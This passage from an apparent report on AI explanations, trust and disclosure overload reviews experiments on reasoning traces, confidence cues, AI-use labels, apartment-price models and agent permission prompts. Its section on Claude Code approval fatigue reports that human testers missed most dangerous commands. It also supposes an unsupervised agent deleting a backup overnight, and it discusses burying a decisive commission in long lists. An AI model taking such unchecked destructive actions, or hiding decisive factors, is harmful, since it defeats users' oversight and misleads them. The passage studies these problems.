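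- In the honesty version, the assistant admitted that it had little training data for one item on the plate, and explained that a confidence of 62.5% meant it was moderately sure.
- In the transparency version, it described finding a similar dish in its training data, a curry it couldn't name, and basing the calorie count on that match. A picture showed how close the match was.
- In the version about bias, it explained that everyone who had labelled the ingredients came from a Western population and that none of them was a chef. They had variously called one item bay leaf, fish, meat, chicken or beef.

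### A formal test of appropriate trust

To find out whether people trusted the assistant as much as it deserved, Mehrotra and colleagues compared three facts about each round: who was actually better at the task, who the person believed was better, and whom the person chose. Whoever's answer was closer to the correct one counted as more trustworthy. Trust was appropriate in either of these cases:

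- the person believed the AI was better, the AI was at least as close, and the person chose the AI;
- the person believed they were better themselves, they were at least as close, and they chose themselves.

Suppose the options are 25, 66, 97 and 143 calories, and the correct answer is 97. The person's answer is 66 and the AI's is 143. The person is off by 31 calories and the AI by 46, so the person is more trustworthy in this round. The verdict then depends on what the person believes and chooses.

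| The person believes | The person chooses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is better | The AI | Over-trust |
| The AI is better | Themselves | Inconsistency with a good outcome |
| They are better themselves | Themselves | Appropriate trust |
| They are better themselves | The AI | Inconsistency with a bad outcome |

If the AI had said 97 instead, a person who believed in their own answer and chose it would have shown under-trust.

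In this test, "appropriate" doesn't mean successful. In the worked case both answers are wrong, so the person loses ten points whichever they choose.

The test's result also depends partly on luck. Someone who has watched the assistant get four dishes right has good reason to trust it on the fifth. If it then makes a mistake and the person's own guess was closer, the test counts this as over-trust, even though nothing the person knew suggested the assistant would be wrong.

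### What openness changed

Only openness about bias clearly made trust more appropriate. Each row below covers 600 rounds.

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Inconsistency, good outcome | Inconsistency, bad outcome | Under-trust | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 32.7% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 28.5% | 6.8% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 30.2% | 6.8% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
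| Openness about bias | 55.2% | 21.8% | 6.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Most of the 13-point gain over the baseline was matched by a drop in the category for inconsistency with a good outcome, which covers rounds where people picked whoever was at least as accurate but reported a belief that didn't fit the choice. Adding that category to appropriate trust gives the share of rounds in which people chose well, whatever they believed. That share was 74.5% at baseline, 71.8% with honesty, 71.2% with transparency and 77.0% with openness about bias. So the bias explanations mainly brought people's stated beliefs into line with their choices and did little to improve the choices.

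Some of the inconsistency had nothing to do with trust. One participant reported deliberately going against their stated belief to see what would happen to their score. When a person and the assistant had picked the same number, the person still had to choose between them, though the choice made no difference. Anyone who forgot to use the tick-box counted as believing in themselves.

The trust meter gave a different result, as only honesty had a clear effect. It raised trust by 7.84 points on the 100-point scale in rounds where the assistant was wrong, and by about 3.2 points (7.84 − 4.63) in rounds where it was right. Transparency added 0.68 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A warning about low confidence seems to have reduced the trust lost after a mistake, which is reasonable, since an assistant that admits it may be wrong hasn't misled the user when it is.

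Accuracy mattered more than any explanation. In the baseline group, a right answer put the meter roughly 14 to 17 points higher than a wrong one did, depending on how the previous round had gone.

One participant found the transparency version "simply too much of information". Another couldn't see how the labels for best, good and unsure matches helped, because everything looked almost the same. On average, though, participants rated all four kinds of explanation about equally helpful, between 6.3 and 6.7 out of 10.

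Honesty therefore raised users' trust ratings without making their trust noticeably more appropriate, while openness about bias made trust more appropriate without clearly raising the ratings. A company choosing between the two kinds of explanation would have picked honesty if it went by the ratings, and openness about bias if it used the formal test of whether trust was appropriate.

### What the experiment could not detect

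Mehrotra and colleagues wanted to study integrity, but they measured trustworthiness only by accuracy. An assistant that copied its answers from a leaked key would have received a perfect score, because the score didn't depend on whether its principles were acceptable or whether its account matched its conduct. The experiment therefore shows how people react to displays of integrity, but not whether they trust a system with integrity more than one without it.

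The scoring also favoured trusting the AI. Nobody can be closer than an exactly right answer, so a person who ticked the box and chose the assistant every time would have shown "appropriate" trust in at least 11 of the 15 rounds, or 73%, well above the best group's 55.2%. An explanation that only made people more willing to believe the assistant would therefore have looked like an improvement. The researchers think the bias explanations worked by increasing trust. One participant in that group called the assistant "more trustworthy than my common sense because I haven't seen the data". Another used the explanation as intended. When told that the assistant wasn't sure about a vegetable, this person kept their own answer and was right.

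The four groups' explanations differed in more than the principle they expressed. The integrity explanations averaged 125 to 130 words, compared with 55 for the baseline, and only the transparency version included an extra visual. All three integrity versions mentioned uncertainty, so all three groups, not just the honesty group, were told that the assistant might be wrong. Any of these factors could have affected the results.

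The assistant also described itself as honest. One participant who saw the honesty version said it "mostly talks about being honest" and added, "I think it is, so I trust it". By Liao and Sundar's standard, few cues are easier to produce than such a claim. A comparison group that got the same facts without the claim would have shown how much of the 7.84 points was due to it.

The weak showing of transparency is the most relevant result here and the hardest to interpret. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and they describe the transparency version as giving a view of the assistant's workings "without necessarily prioritizing the accuracy or truthfulness of the information provided". But a transparent account also has to be true. The bias version arguably came closer to that, since it described whose judgements lay behind the answer and where those people had disagreed. One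 reading is that a specific account of a weakness helps more than a vague account of a method. Testing this would require another experiment, with both kinds of explanation kept to the same length.

### Older studies of older systems

Studies from before the spread of chatbots often reported that people trust transparent systems more. Most of these studies used a scoring program or a classifier, and some used no system. For example, Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, gave 320 people written descriptions of how an AI would help set a prison sentence or plan a customer's meals. The descriptions varied in seven ways, which made 128 combinations, and each person rated two.

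People rated the trustworthiness of decision processes on a four-point scale. The average rating was 2.4 if someone examining the model could understand exactly why it made a decision, and 2.1 if nobody could. Promising information about how developers had trained and tested the model made a slightly larger difference (2.4 against 2.0), while promising to reveal the model's confidence made hardly any difference.

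Part of the effect of training information comes from how the questionnaire measured trustworthiness. One of the four items asked whether the decision-maker needed more information about how the model had been trained and tested, and agreeing lowered the score. A description that promised this information was bound to do better on that item. But the item doesn't explain the whole effect, because people also liked such processes more on a separate scale without it (2.4 against 1.9).

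Participants in this study rated the promise of openness, without reading an explanation or discovering that the AI had been wrong. Their comments suggest why openness appealed to them. One person wrote of a process with no training information, "It makes me think they are hiding something". People link openness with integrity because they infer bad principles from silence, as this person did. Ashoori and Weisz nevertheless left integrity out of their questionnaire, although an established trust scale includes it. They noted the criticism that nobody had explained what it means for a machine to act with integrity.

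Experiments in which people used a working system gave less encouraging results. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was correct. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing an AI's confidence made people's trust match the system's reliability more closely but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Both studies used systems that gave short, structured explanations, such as a list of the features that counted most. Language models give fluent paragraphs instead, so it was unclear whether the findings would apply to them.

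### When users can read a model's reasoning

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have studied people who see a language model's reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes the trace a model produces from how a product presents it, and points out that even a faithful trace can leave users unable to spot an error.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the main forms. The participants were high-school graduates, who judged answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Someone who believed every answer would have scored only 50%, so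 blind trust didn't have the advantage it had in the Delft experiment.

Each group had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the raw trace, a summary of it, an explanation another model wrote afterwards to support the answer, or arguments on both sides.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
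|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. The conclusion fits the explanations written afterwards somewhat better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose by 3.8 percentage points. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that rise amounts to about four judgements. The apparent benefit of seeing both sides amounts to about seven judgements, a promising result that should be repeated with more people.

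People who saw the raw trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People said that the traces helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for explanations written afterwards, even though those explanations came from a different model, DeepSeek-V3, which had no part in producing the answers.

People also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they didn't find the trace helpful. This doesn't necessarily mean that finding a trace helpful causes mistakes, because someone who already believes an answer may call its trace helpful for that reason.

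Agreement can affect how people judge the reasoning in the same way. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberately flawed chains of reasoning, in which people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. Those who agreed more, and trusted more, found fewer of the errors. People seldom noticed missing steps, perhaps because everyday arguments often leave premises unstated. If this holds more generally, an explanation that leaves out the commission has the kind of flaw that the dishwasher buyer is least likely to notice.

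People also can't easily tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues found that users who saw only faithful explanations and users who saw only unfaithful ones rated the answers as equally trustworthy. A retailer that replaced a false note with a true one would therefore not get better ratings from users. This is a reason not to make whoever optimises those ratings responsible for faithfulness.

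### More agreement, and what helps people disagree

Larger experiments also find that explanations make people follow a language model more often, but they find much less evidence that people judge better as a result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people were shown an AI's predictions while making their own on two datasets. They followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when it came alone. The effect tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people noticed the attempt to persuade them. Their accuracy didn't differ reliably between the conditions.

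*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced it on wrong ones. People were also less likely to follow a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

This fits the argument that openness is more useful when people can check it than when it is only for show. A source lets people look at something the model didn't write. People can spot an inconsistency without knowing anything about the subject, and it gives them a reason to doubt the answer. Most fluent explanations provide neither, only reasons to believe the answer, which a model can produce almost as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

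*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of loan decisions in which He and colleagues let people question an AI in conversation about its advice. Compared with conventional explanations, this increased people's understanding and trust, but also made them rely on the AI too much. Understanding a system better evidently doesn't guarantee that people will judge better when to follow it.

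### Reasoning that crowds out what the user knows

People often know something relevant that the AI doesn't. For example, a buyer may know that her kitchen floor slopes, and a manager may have met a job candidate. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how being able to read the AI's reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge.

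The 752 participants played hiring managers. After studying ten past decisions, they predicted whether each new candidate should be hired, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them plainly that the AI didn't have this rating.

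One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Another read a brief version of the model's reasoning, and a third read an extensive version with three arguments for the same conclusion.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same facts | Agreed with the AI, extra fact | Gain in accuracy from the extra fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
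| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Everyone followed the AI less when they had a fact it lacked, as they should have. But those who could read its reasoning adjusted less and gained less from the extra fact. Suppose a candidate had a good degree, long experience and a very poor rating for fit, and the AI didn't have the rating. It would give sound reasons for hiring based on the degree and experience, but couldn't mention the rating, which should have decided the matter.

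Chen and colleagues call the higher agreement "trust", though in this report's terms it is reliance. They think the gains were smaller because over-trust displaced people's own knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain because they also report that seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy with the first 20 candidates, and people who start with higher accuracy have less room to improve. The task was also artificial, since a formula had sorted the candidates into hires and rejections.

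Brief and extensive reasoning had similar effects on agreement. Shortening the text didn't restore people's use of their own knowledge, so length was not the main problem in this experiment.

The trace helped people a little in the exam experiment but held them back in the hiring experiment. This may be because most people judging exam answers had no answer of their own to compare with the model's, so the trace gave them something to work with. The hiring managers had better information than the model, and its reasoning may have drawn their attention away from that information. One result in the exam experiment fits this explanation. People who said they knew the answer to a problem at once judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 63.6% with a trace. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 46.7% and 58.9%. The first pair of figures is uncertain,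 however, because few participants can have known any answers at once.

This suggests that explaining the assistant's reasoning is most useful to the dishwasher buyer on matters she knows little about, such as repair records, and riskiest when the choice should depend on her own circumstances. The assistant could ask about those circumstances before it recommends anything. Chen and colleagues suggest testing a similar approach in which the AI seeks out what the user knows before it makes a recommendation.

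### Thinking for display

Cox and colleagues tested a display of reasoning that, unlike those in the experiments described so far, didn't have to concern the answer. They asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them, and the chatbot replied with a suggestion. Two of the three groups saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds before the suggestion.

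The researchers had instructed a language model, GPT-4o, to write the text in the panel as a sentence or two about the chatbot's values, so the text was not a trace. One group read that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and non-judgemental, and another read that it would draw on reliable knowledge and expert guidance. The instructions for writing the suggestion itself were the same in all three groups.

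People who read the promise of expertise still rated the chatbot higher for understanding and trust, at 71.6 out of 100, compared with 61.7 from those who saw no thinking. Only one of the four questions behind this score was directly about trust. The others were about whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The promise of empathy made the chatbot seem warmer but didn't clearly raise the score for understanding and trust. Neither promise made it seem more competent.

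One participant in the expertise group said that the panel "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The panel did contain that statement, but nothing in the set-up made the advice depend on any source. The participant mistook a statement of intent for a report of what the system had done, which is easy to do when the statement is presented as thinking.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the agent in Delft that announced its own honesty. It gives some reason to suspect that part of that agent's effect came from the announcement, because people trusted the chatbot more after a message that told them nothing about how it had chosen its advice. But participants who thought of chatbots as tools called the emotional version patronising or inauthentic, and one was irritated by the wait.

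These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models are probably wrong less often, which makes following them safer on average, but flaws in the reasons they give may also be harder to spot. The present results don't show which effect is larger.

### Admitting that AI was used

Researchers have separately studied how people react when they learn that AI played any part at all. They usually find that trust falls, which some call the transparency dilemma. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate and become less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The experimenters thought people took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

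A penalty that also applies to true headlines by human writers isn't appropriate distrust, because it doesn't depend on anything about the headline. In another study they recount, readers had less trust in articles labelled as AI-generated, even though they judged those articles accurate and fair. Disclosing the articles' sources reduced this effect.

Prajod and colleagues tested whether a fuller notice would help. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news articles, making small changes in some cases and generating most of the text in others. Forty people read these articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. For a heavily rewritten article, the one-line notice was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed notice listed the tasks the tool had performed, such as drafting and factual synthesis, stated that human editors had reviewed the result,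 and gave an address for reporting errors.

Only the detailed notice reduced trust and the share of people willing to subscribe to the fictional outlet that published the articles. Either notice made people more likely to spend a token to find out an article's source, and the detailed notice had the stronger effect. Yet around two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

That preference is understandable. Readers may want information because it might lower their trust, just as a house buyer wants a surveyor's report to find any defects. Checking more sources is also a sensible response to learning that a program drafted the news. But interest in the topic seems to have driven much of the checking, so it isn't a pure measure of suspicion.

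The study is small, and its design makes the cause of the drop hard to identify. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so tiredness or growing suspicion could have contributed to the drop. The detailed notices also made the AI's role sound bigger, so readers may have reacted to how much AI they thought was involved rather than to the amount of detail. For a lightly edited article, the one-line notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing just before publication, while the detailed notice mentioned suggestions on structure, language and fact-checking.

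The headline experiments and the news study compare people who know that AI was involved with people who may assume it wasn't, so the drop in trust includes the effect of people's general views of AI. These studies don't test openness about how a decision was reached. In the Delft, exam and hiring experiments, everybody knew that the answers came from an AI, and only the explanation of those answers changed. The detailed news notice describes how the article was produced, with software drafting the text and an editor reviewing it. It doesn't explain why some facts were included and others left out, which is the decision comparable to a ranking of dishwashers.

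The two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a retailer that has never mentioned AI adds the line "Our AI ranked these machines mainly by repair records", and sales fall. Customers may dislike the use of AI or the ranking rule, and the retailer can't tell which from the sales figures. To find out, it would have to tell all its customers that an AI made the ranking, but explain the rule to only half of them.

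## When disclosure overwhelms the user

A retailer that explains its ranking rule must also decide how much to explain. Too much detail may bother some customers, even though they can ignore what they don't need. In the Delft experiment, one participant complained of too much information, although the longer explanations averaged no more than 130 words.

Information overload occurs when added information makes a person's understanding or decisions worse. Skipping a long text is not enough to show overload. A buyer who skips a 40-page notice knows as much as she would have without it, though its existence may reassure her. She suffers from overload if a shorter notice would have left her knowing more or choosing better.

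### How more information can do harm

People can keep only a few things in mind while they think. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four. The refused loan applicant can just hold the lender's short explanation in her head, because it has four numbers: three deductions of 40, 35 and 15 points, and the 30 points she has to recover. She can see that removing either of the larger deductions would be enough. If the lender adds an entry for each of the model's other 47 features, all of them zeros, she has to keep looking back for the numbers that matter. Pen and paper would help, since the limit applies to what she can hold in her head.

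Extra entries in a disclosure can harm a user even if she understands all of them, because they take her attention from the one that matters. Suppose a shopping assistant weighs 400 factors and the retailer lists them all, but one factor, the commission, decided which dishwasher came first. A buyer who reads eight entries at random has a 2% chance of seeing the commission. If the list had 40 entries, she would have a 20% chance. Readers tend to start at the top, so in practice her chance depends mostly on where the retailer puts the commission.

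Reading also takes time. Suppose each entry takes 30 seconds to read, and learning about the commission would save the buyer €50. Reading eight entries then takes four minutes and is worth 2% of €50, or €1, on average. That is €15 an hour if the list contains a factor like the commission. If only one list in ten does, the average falls to €1.50 an hour, and it is sensible for her to skip the list. Someone borrowing thousands of euros has reason to read much more, but she also has to decide whether to read before she knows what the text contains.

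People decide whether to read a notice partly from experience, which leads to habituation. Someone who has dismissed 100 harmless notices expects the next one to be harmless and eventually stops reading them. Unlike the other problems, habituation requires repetition, and it can occur even with one-line notices. Dismissing a notice is usually the right choice. If one notice in 1,000 matters, a person who dismisses them all is right 99.9% of the time but misses the one that matters.

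### The apartment-price experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether seeing more of a model helps people. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and distance from the subway.

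The model was a simple formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added the results. Some participants saw a model that used only bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one that used all eight features. Within each group, some saw the weights (a "clear" model) and others saw only the features and the predicted price (a "black box"). The researchers built the two formulas to agree on nearly all the apartments they used, so the quality of the advice hardly differed among these four groups. A fifth group had no model.

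The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, they judged 12 new ones, each in three steps:

1. The participant guessed what the model would predict.
2. The model's prediction appeared.
3. The participant gave their own estimate of the price.

The first ten apartments were ordinary. The table gives the average results for them.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
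|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, clear | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, clear | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two weights were best at guessing the model's predictions. They didn't follow the model significantly more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although all four groups would have made smaller errors by copying it. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing its predictions, even though they had the whole formula. Their own estimates were also slightly worse, by at most $16,000 on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

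The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. Both formulas added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they overpriced small apartments with unusually many bathrooms. The researchers invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The four groups that had a model gave average estimates between $1.25 million and $1.48 million, and people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't.

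The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so the researchers could compare the estimates with its sale price. People with a clear model made larger errors than people with a black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected a clear model to help people notice the model's mistakes. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices one-tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country, and the main results were the same.

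### Whether overload explains the missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. Their fourth experiment supports this. It used only the two-feature model, and half of the 800 participants saw a message that flagged unusual apartments as possible outliers. Without the message, people priced the three-bathroom apartment at an average of $1.43 million if they saw the weights and $1.32 million if they didn't. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. People who saw the weights could evidently correct the mistake once something drew their attention to it.

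The third experiment, with 1,000 people, complicates the explanation. Participants estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. This time the visible weights did no detectable harm. Perhaps people had already noticed the odd layouts when they had nothing else to look at.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, could also account for this. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the weights correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price. The others seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they had a lower guess in front of them. In the third experiment, participants saw their own earlier estimate instead. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step,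 and seeing the weights still did harm, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

The number of features made little difference to whether people caught the mistake, which is a harder problem for the overload account. If the amount of information were to blame, eight weights should have done clearly more harm than two, which fit comfortably within working memory. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they mean an overload of visual attention, which affects what people notice on a screen, rather than a strain on working memory. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about distraction.

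The weights may also have made the price look justified. In the first experiment, people who saw the two weights were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box. There was no such difference in the second experiment. The fourth experiment can't separate misplaced confidence from inattention, because a message about outliers would correct both. Tracking people's eyes or asking them to think aloud might separate the two, but the researchers did neither.

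The harm from the visible weights is therefore much clearer than its cause. The participants were also members of the public using a simple formula, so the findings may not apply to experts or to the fluent paragraphs that language models write.

### Interviews about overload, and a theory of lost control

Later work often takes overload for granted. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts to work out how AI systems should explain things. One of the experts described getting 30 plots from a program that explains a model's output, and being "overwhelmed and angry at the AI, and then I don't trust it either way". This is only one specialist's account, and the specialist was speaking hypothetically.

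The nursing staff worked under pressure that few experiments reproduce. One described going on autopilot after ten shifts in a row. According to the researchers' notes, staff often read only the first sentence of a long text. The notes also record that they wanted only the main point at busy times but tolerated more detail on quiet evening shifts. The right length for an explanation may therefore vary for the same person within a day.

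Much of what the staff discussed, though, was documentation and training rather than an AI system's account of its own decision. Meske and colleagues also recruited the experts from their own professional network and sorted the experts' comments under five headings chosen in advance, including one on information overload. The interviews are a good source of ideas about what overload feels like at work, but they can't show how common it is or whether it worsened anyone's decisions.

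Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a theory of why explanations sometimes backfire. In their view, when an explanation shows people that the AI considered something they didn't, they question their own judgement. These doubts use up working memory. When the load exceeds a person's capacity, they feel less in control and eventually stop using the AI, even if the explanation is correct.

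The theory treats the sense of control as a quantity that fluctuates at random around a trend. The trend depends on the level of information, *I*, which runs from 0 to 5:

trend = 0.10 − 0.05 × *I* − 0.01 × *I*²

The trend is positive when the amount of information, *I*, is small and becomes negative once *I* passes about 1.53. At *I* = 4 the trend is −0.26, and the theory predicts that a typical user will give up after about 25 minutes. People with more working memory should last longer.

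Nobody has yet published a test of these predictions on people. Margondai and Mouloua report that simulations confirmed all five of their main predictions, but the simulated users followed the same equations as the predictions. The agreement shows that the calculations are consistent, but not whether people behave this way. They also set the numbers in the trend to reproduce a pattern they believed earlier studies had found, in which some explanation helps and too much hurts. They cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues for that pattern, although, judging by its title, the paper is about a different subject, reducing over-reliance on AI.

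Margondai and Mouloua report that decisions are best at an information level of 2, but their formula for the quality of a decision, 10 × *I* × exp(−0.04 × *I*²), is highest at about 3.5. A designer using the theory to decide how much to disclose would need to know which figure to use. The general idea that the same explanation may help a fresh user and burden a tired one is plausible, and it fits what the nursing staff described. Margondai and Mouloua say that experiments with people are under way.

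### When an AI agent keeps asking for permission

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions, such as running commands or changing files, to carry out a task. Developers have commonly kept users in charge by having the agent ask before it acts. Each request discloses what the agent is about to do and, unlike most explanations, gives the user a chance to stop it.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, worked this way by default. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task.

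Users could have read every request carefully and still approved 97% of them, because most were probably for safe, routine commands. Plans also give people more to disagree about than commands do. Still, the contrast suggests that the same users will push back when requests are rare and concern something they care about.

To measure attention directly, researchers have to know which requests a user should have refused. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it was harmless. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

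Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habituation could explain this drop, but so could tiredness. Because testers failed to refuse more than four in five dangerous commands even early on, the requests earlier in the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving requests from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared about files that weren't theirs.

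Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product, which now uses the automated check in place of most requests, so independent replication would be valuable. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its figures on how people avoid the requests are nevertheless consistent with the study. At some point, 62% of users had turned the requests off or told the agent not to ask again about certain kinds of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

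An agent's log of its actions poses the same problem without the interruptions. If an agent takes 400 actions overnight and one of them deletes a backup, a user who checks eight at random in the morning again has a 2% chance of finding it. A full log is therefore a poor way to prevent mistakes, but it is good for working out what went wrong, because once she discovers that the backup is missing, she can search the log for the deletion.

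These figures matter for integrity because a developer can cite the record of approvals after an accident. A developer whose own data show that people miss most dangerous requests can't honestly present 300 approvals as evidence that someone was supervising the agent, even if the user did approve every step.

### Burying a fact in true statements

An organisation can overwhelm people with information by accident or on purpose. A lender may publish all 50 weights because its lawyers want a complete list, without realising that applicants will miss the three that matter. Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) use the term "strategic opacity" for deliberately releasing so much information that people are unlikely to find the part the organisation would rather hide.

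If the retailer has to disclose the commission, it could put it at number 312 on its list of 400 factors, between the colour of the door handle and the length of the power cable. Everything on the list would be true, and the retailer could argue that it has kept its integrity because it withheld nothing and buyers can read to the end.

This defence fails if integrity means adherence to principles that the person relying on you finds acceptable. The retailer's principle is to disclose the commission where buyers won't see it. Few buyers would accept that principle, and the retailer couldn't tell them about it, because the method works only if they don't know about it. The list also misleads buyers about the decision. People expect an explanation of a ranking to make the most important factor easy to find, so a buyer who reads the first 20 entries will reasonably conclude that the ranking depends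 on factors like those.

Burying the commission in the list is in one respect worse than openly refusing to discuss it, because a buyer who is refused knows that something is being withheld, while a buyer who gets the list can believe she has the whole explanation. In another respect it is better than lying, because a persistent buyer or a regulator can still find the commission on the list and hold the retailer to it, whereas a false list would mislead them both.

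A careless lender and a cunning retailer could publish equally unhelpful lists of factors, and outsiders can't see the intention behind either. What the organisation does next is better evidence. If it learns from its own research that nobody finds the decisive factor, and leaves the list alone because sales are good, the overload is no longer an accident. Its other documents can also be evidence, since a company that makes its point in ten words in an advertisement is able to write clearly.

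Language models make this kind of list cheaper to produce. A retailer once had to pay someone to write 400 accurate entries about a dishwasher, but can now generate them for every machine in the shop. Reading them is still almost as much work for the buyer as it was before. She could ask another AI to read them for her, but she would then depend on that system to pick out the entry that mattered.

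### Whether to require disclosures that few people read

Laws that require disclosure may achieve little if people don't take in what they are told. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure of all kinds usually fails because ordinary people don't read most of the disclosures, often can't understand them, and seldom make better decisions with them. Lawmakers keep adding requirements because each one looks inexpensive, but every new notice competes with the existing ones for attention.

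The mechanisms of overload support much of this argument. A buyer who skips a list that is worth €1.50 an hour for her to read is behaving sensibly, so urging her to be more responsible won't change much. The experiments also suggest that laziness isn't the only problem. Participants in the apartment study had the formula on the screen and still missed the mistake in it, and the testers were paid professionals. A disclosure that people don't use can leave them worse off if it lets a company answer complaints by saying it told them.

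Defenders of disclosure reply that auditors, journalists and courts can use documents that almost nobody else opens, and that what they find can protect everyone. In the apartment study, for example, the model's weights distracted participants, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the same weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment that exposed the error.

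Numbers help too. If one buyer who reads eight of 400 entries at random has a 2% chance of seeing the commission, the chance that at least one of 200 such buyers sees it is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

She can then tell the others. But this assumes that the buyers read different entries. If all 200 start at the top and stop after eight, none of them will reach number 312. The protection comes from someone whose job is to read the whole list, such as an auditor. But auditors have limited time too, and an organisation that wants to hide something can give them, like customers, more documents than they can read.

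This reply justifies publishing the full list of weights, but not the belief that publishing it informs the applicant, and much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument therefore still stands. The reply is also much stronger for rules that affect many people, such as a penalty for living in a poor district, than for mistakes about one person. Suppose the applicant's only problem is the payment that her bank wrongly recorded as missed. The weights and the arithmetic are correct, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the model. Only the applicant knows that she paid on time, so she has to notice the entry herself.

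## How to say less without misleading

The refused loan applicant is more likely to notice a payment wrongly recorded as missed if the lender gives her three reasons than if it gives her 50. But whoever chooses the three can leave out the one she would object to. She can't tell from the notice whether this has happened, because any short account has to omit something and readers don't see what.

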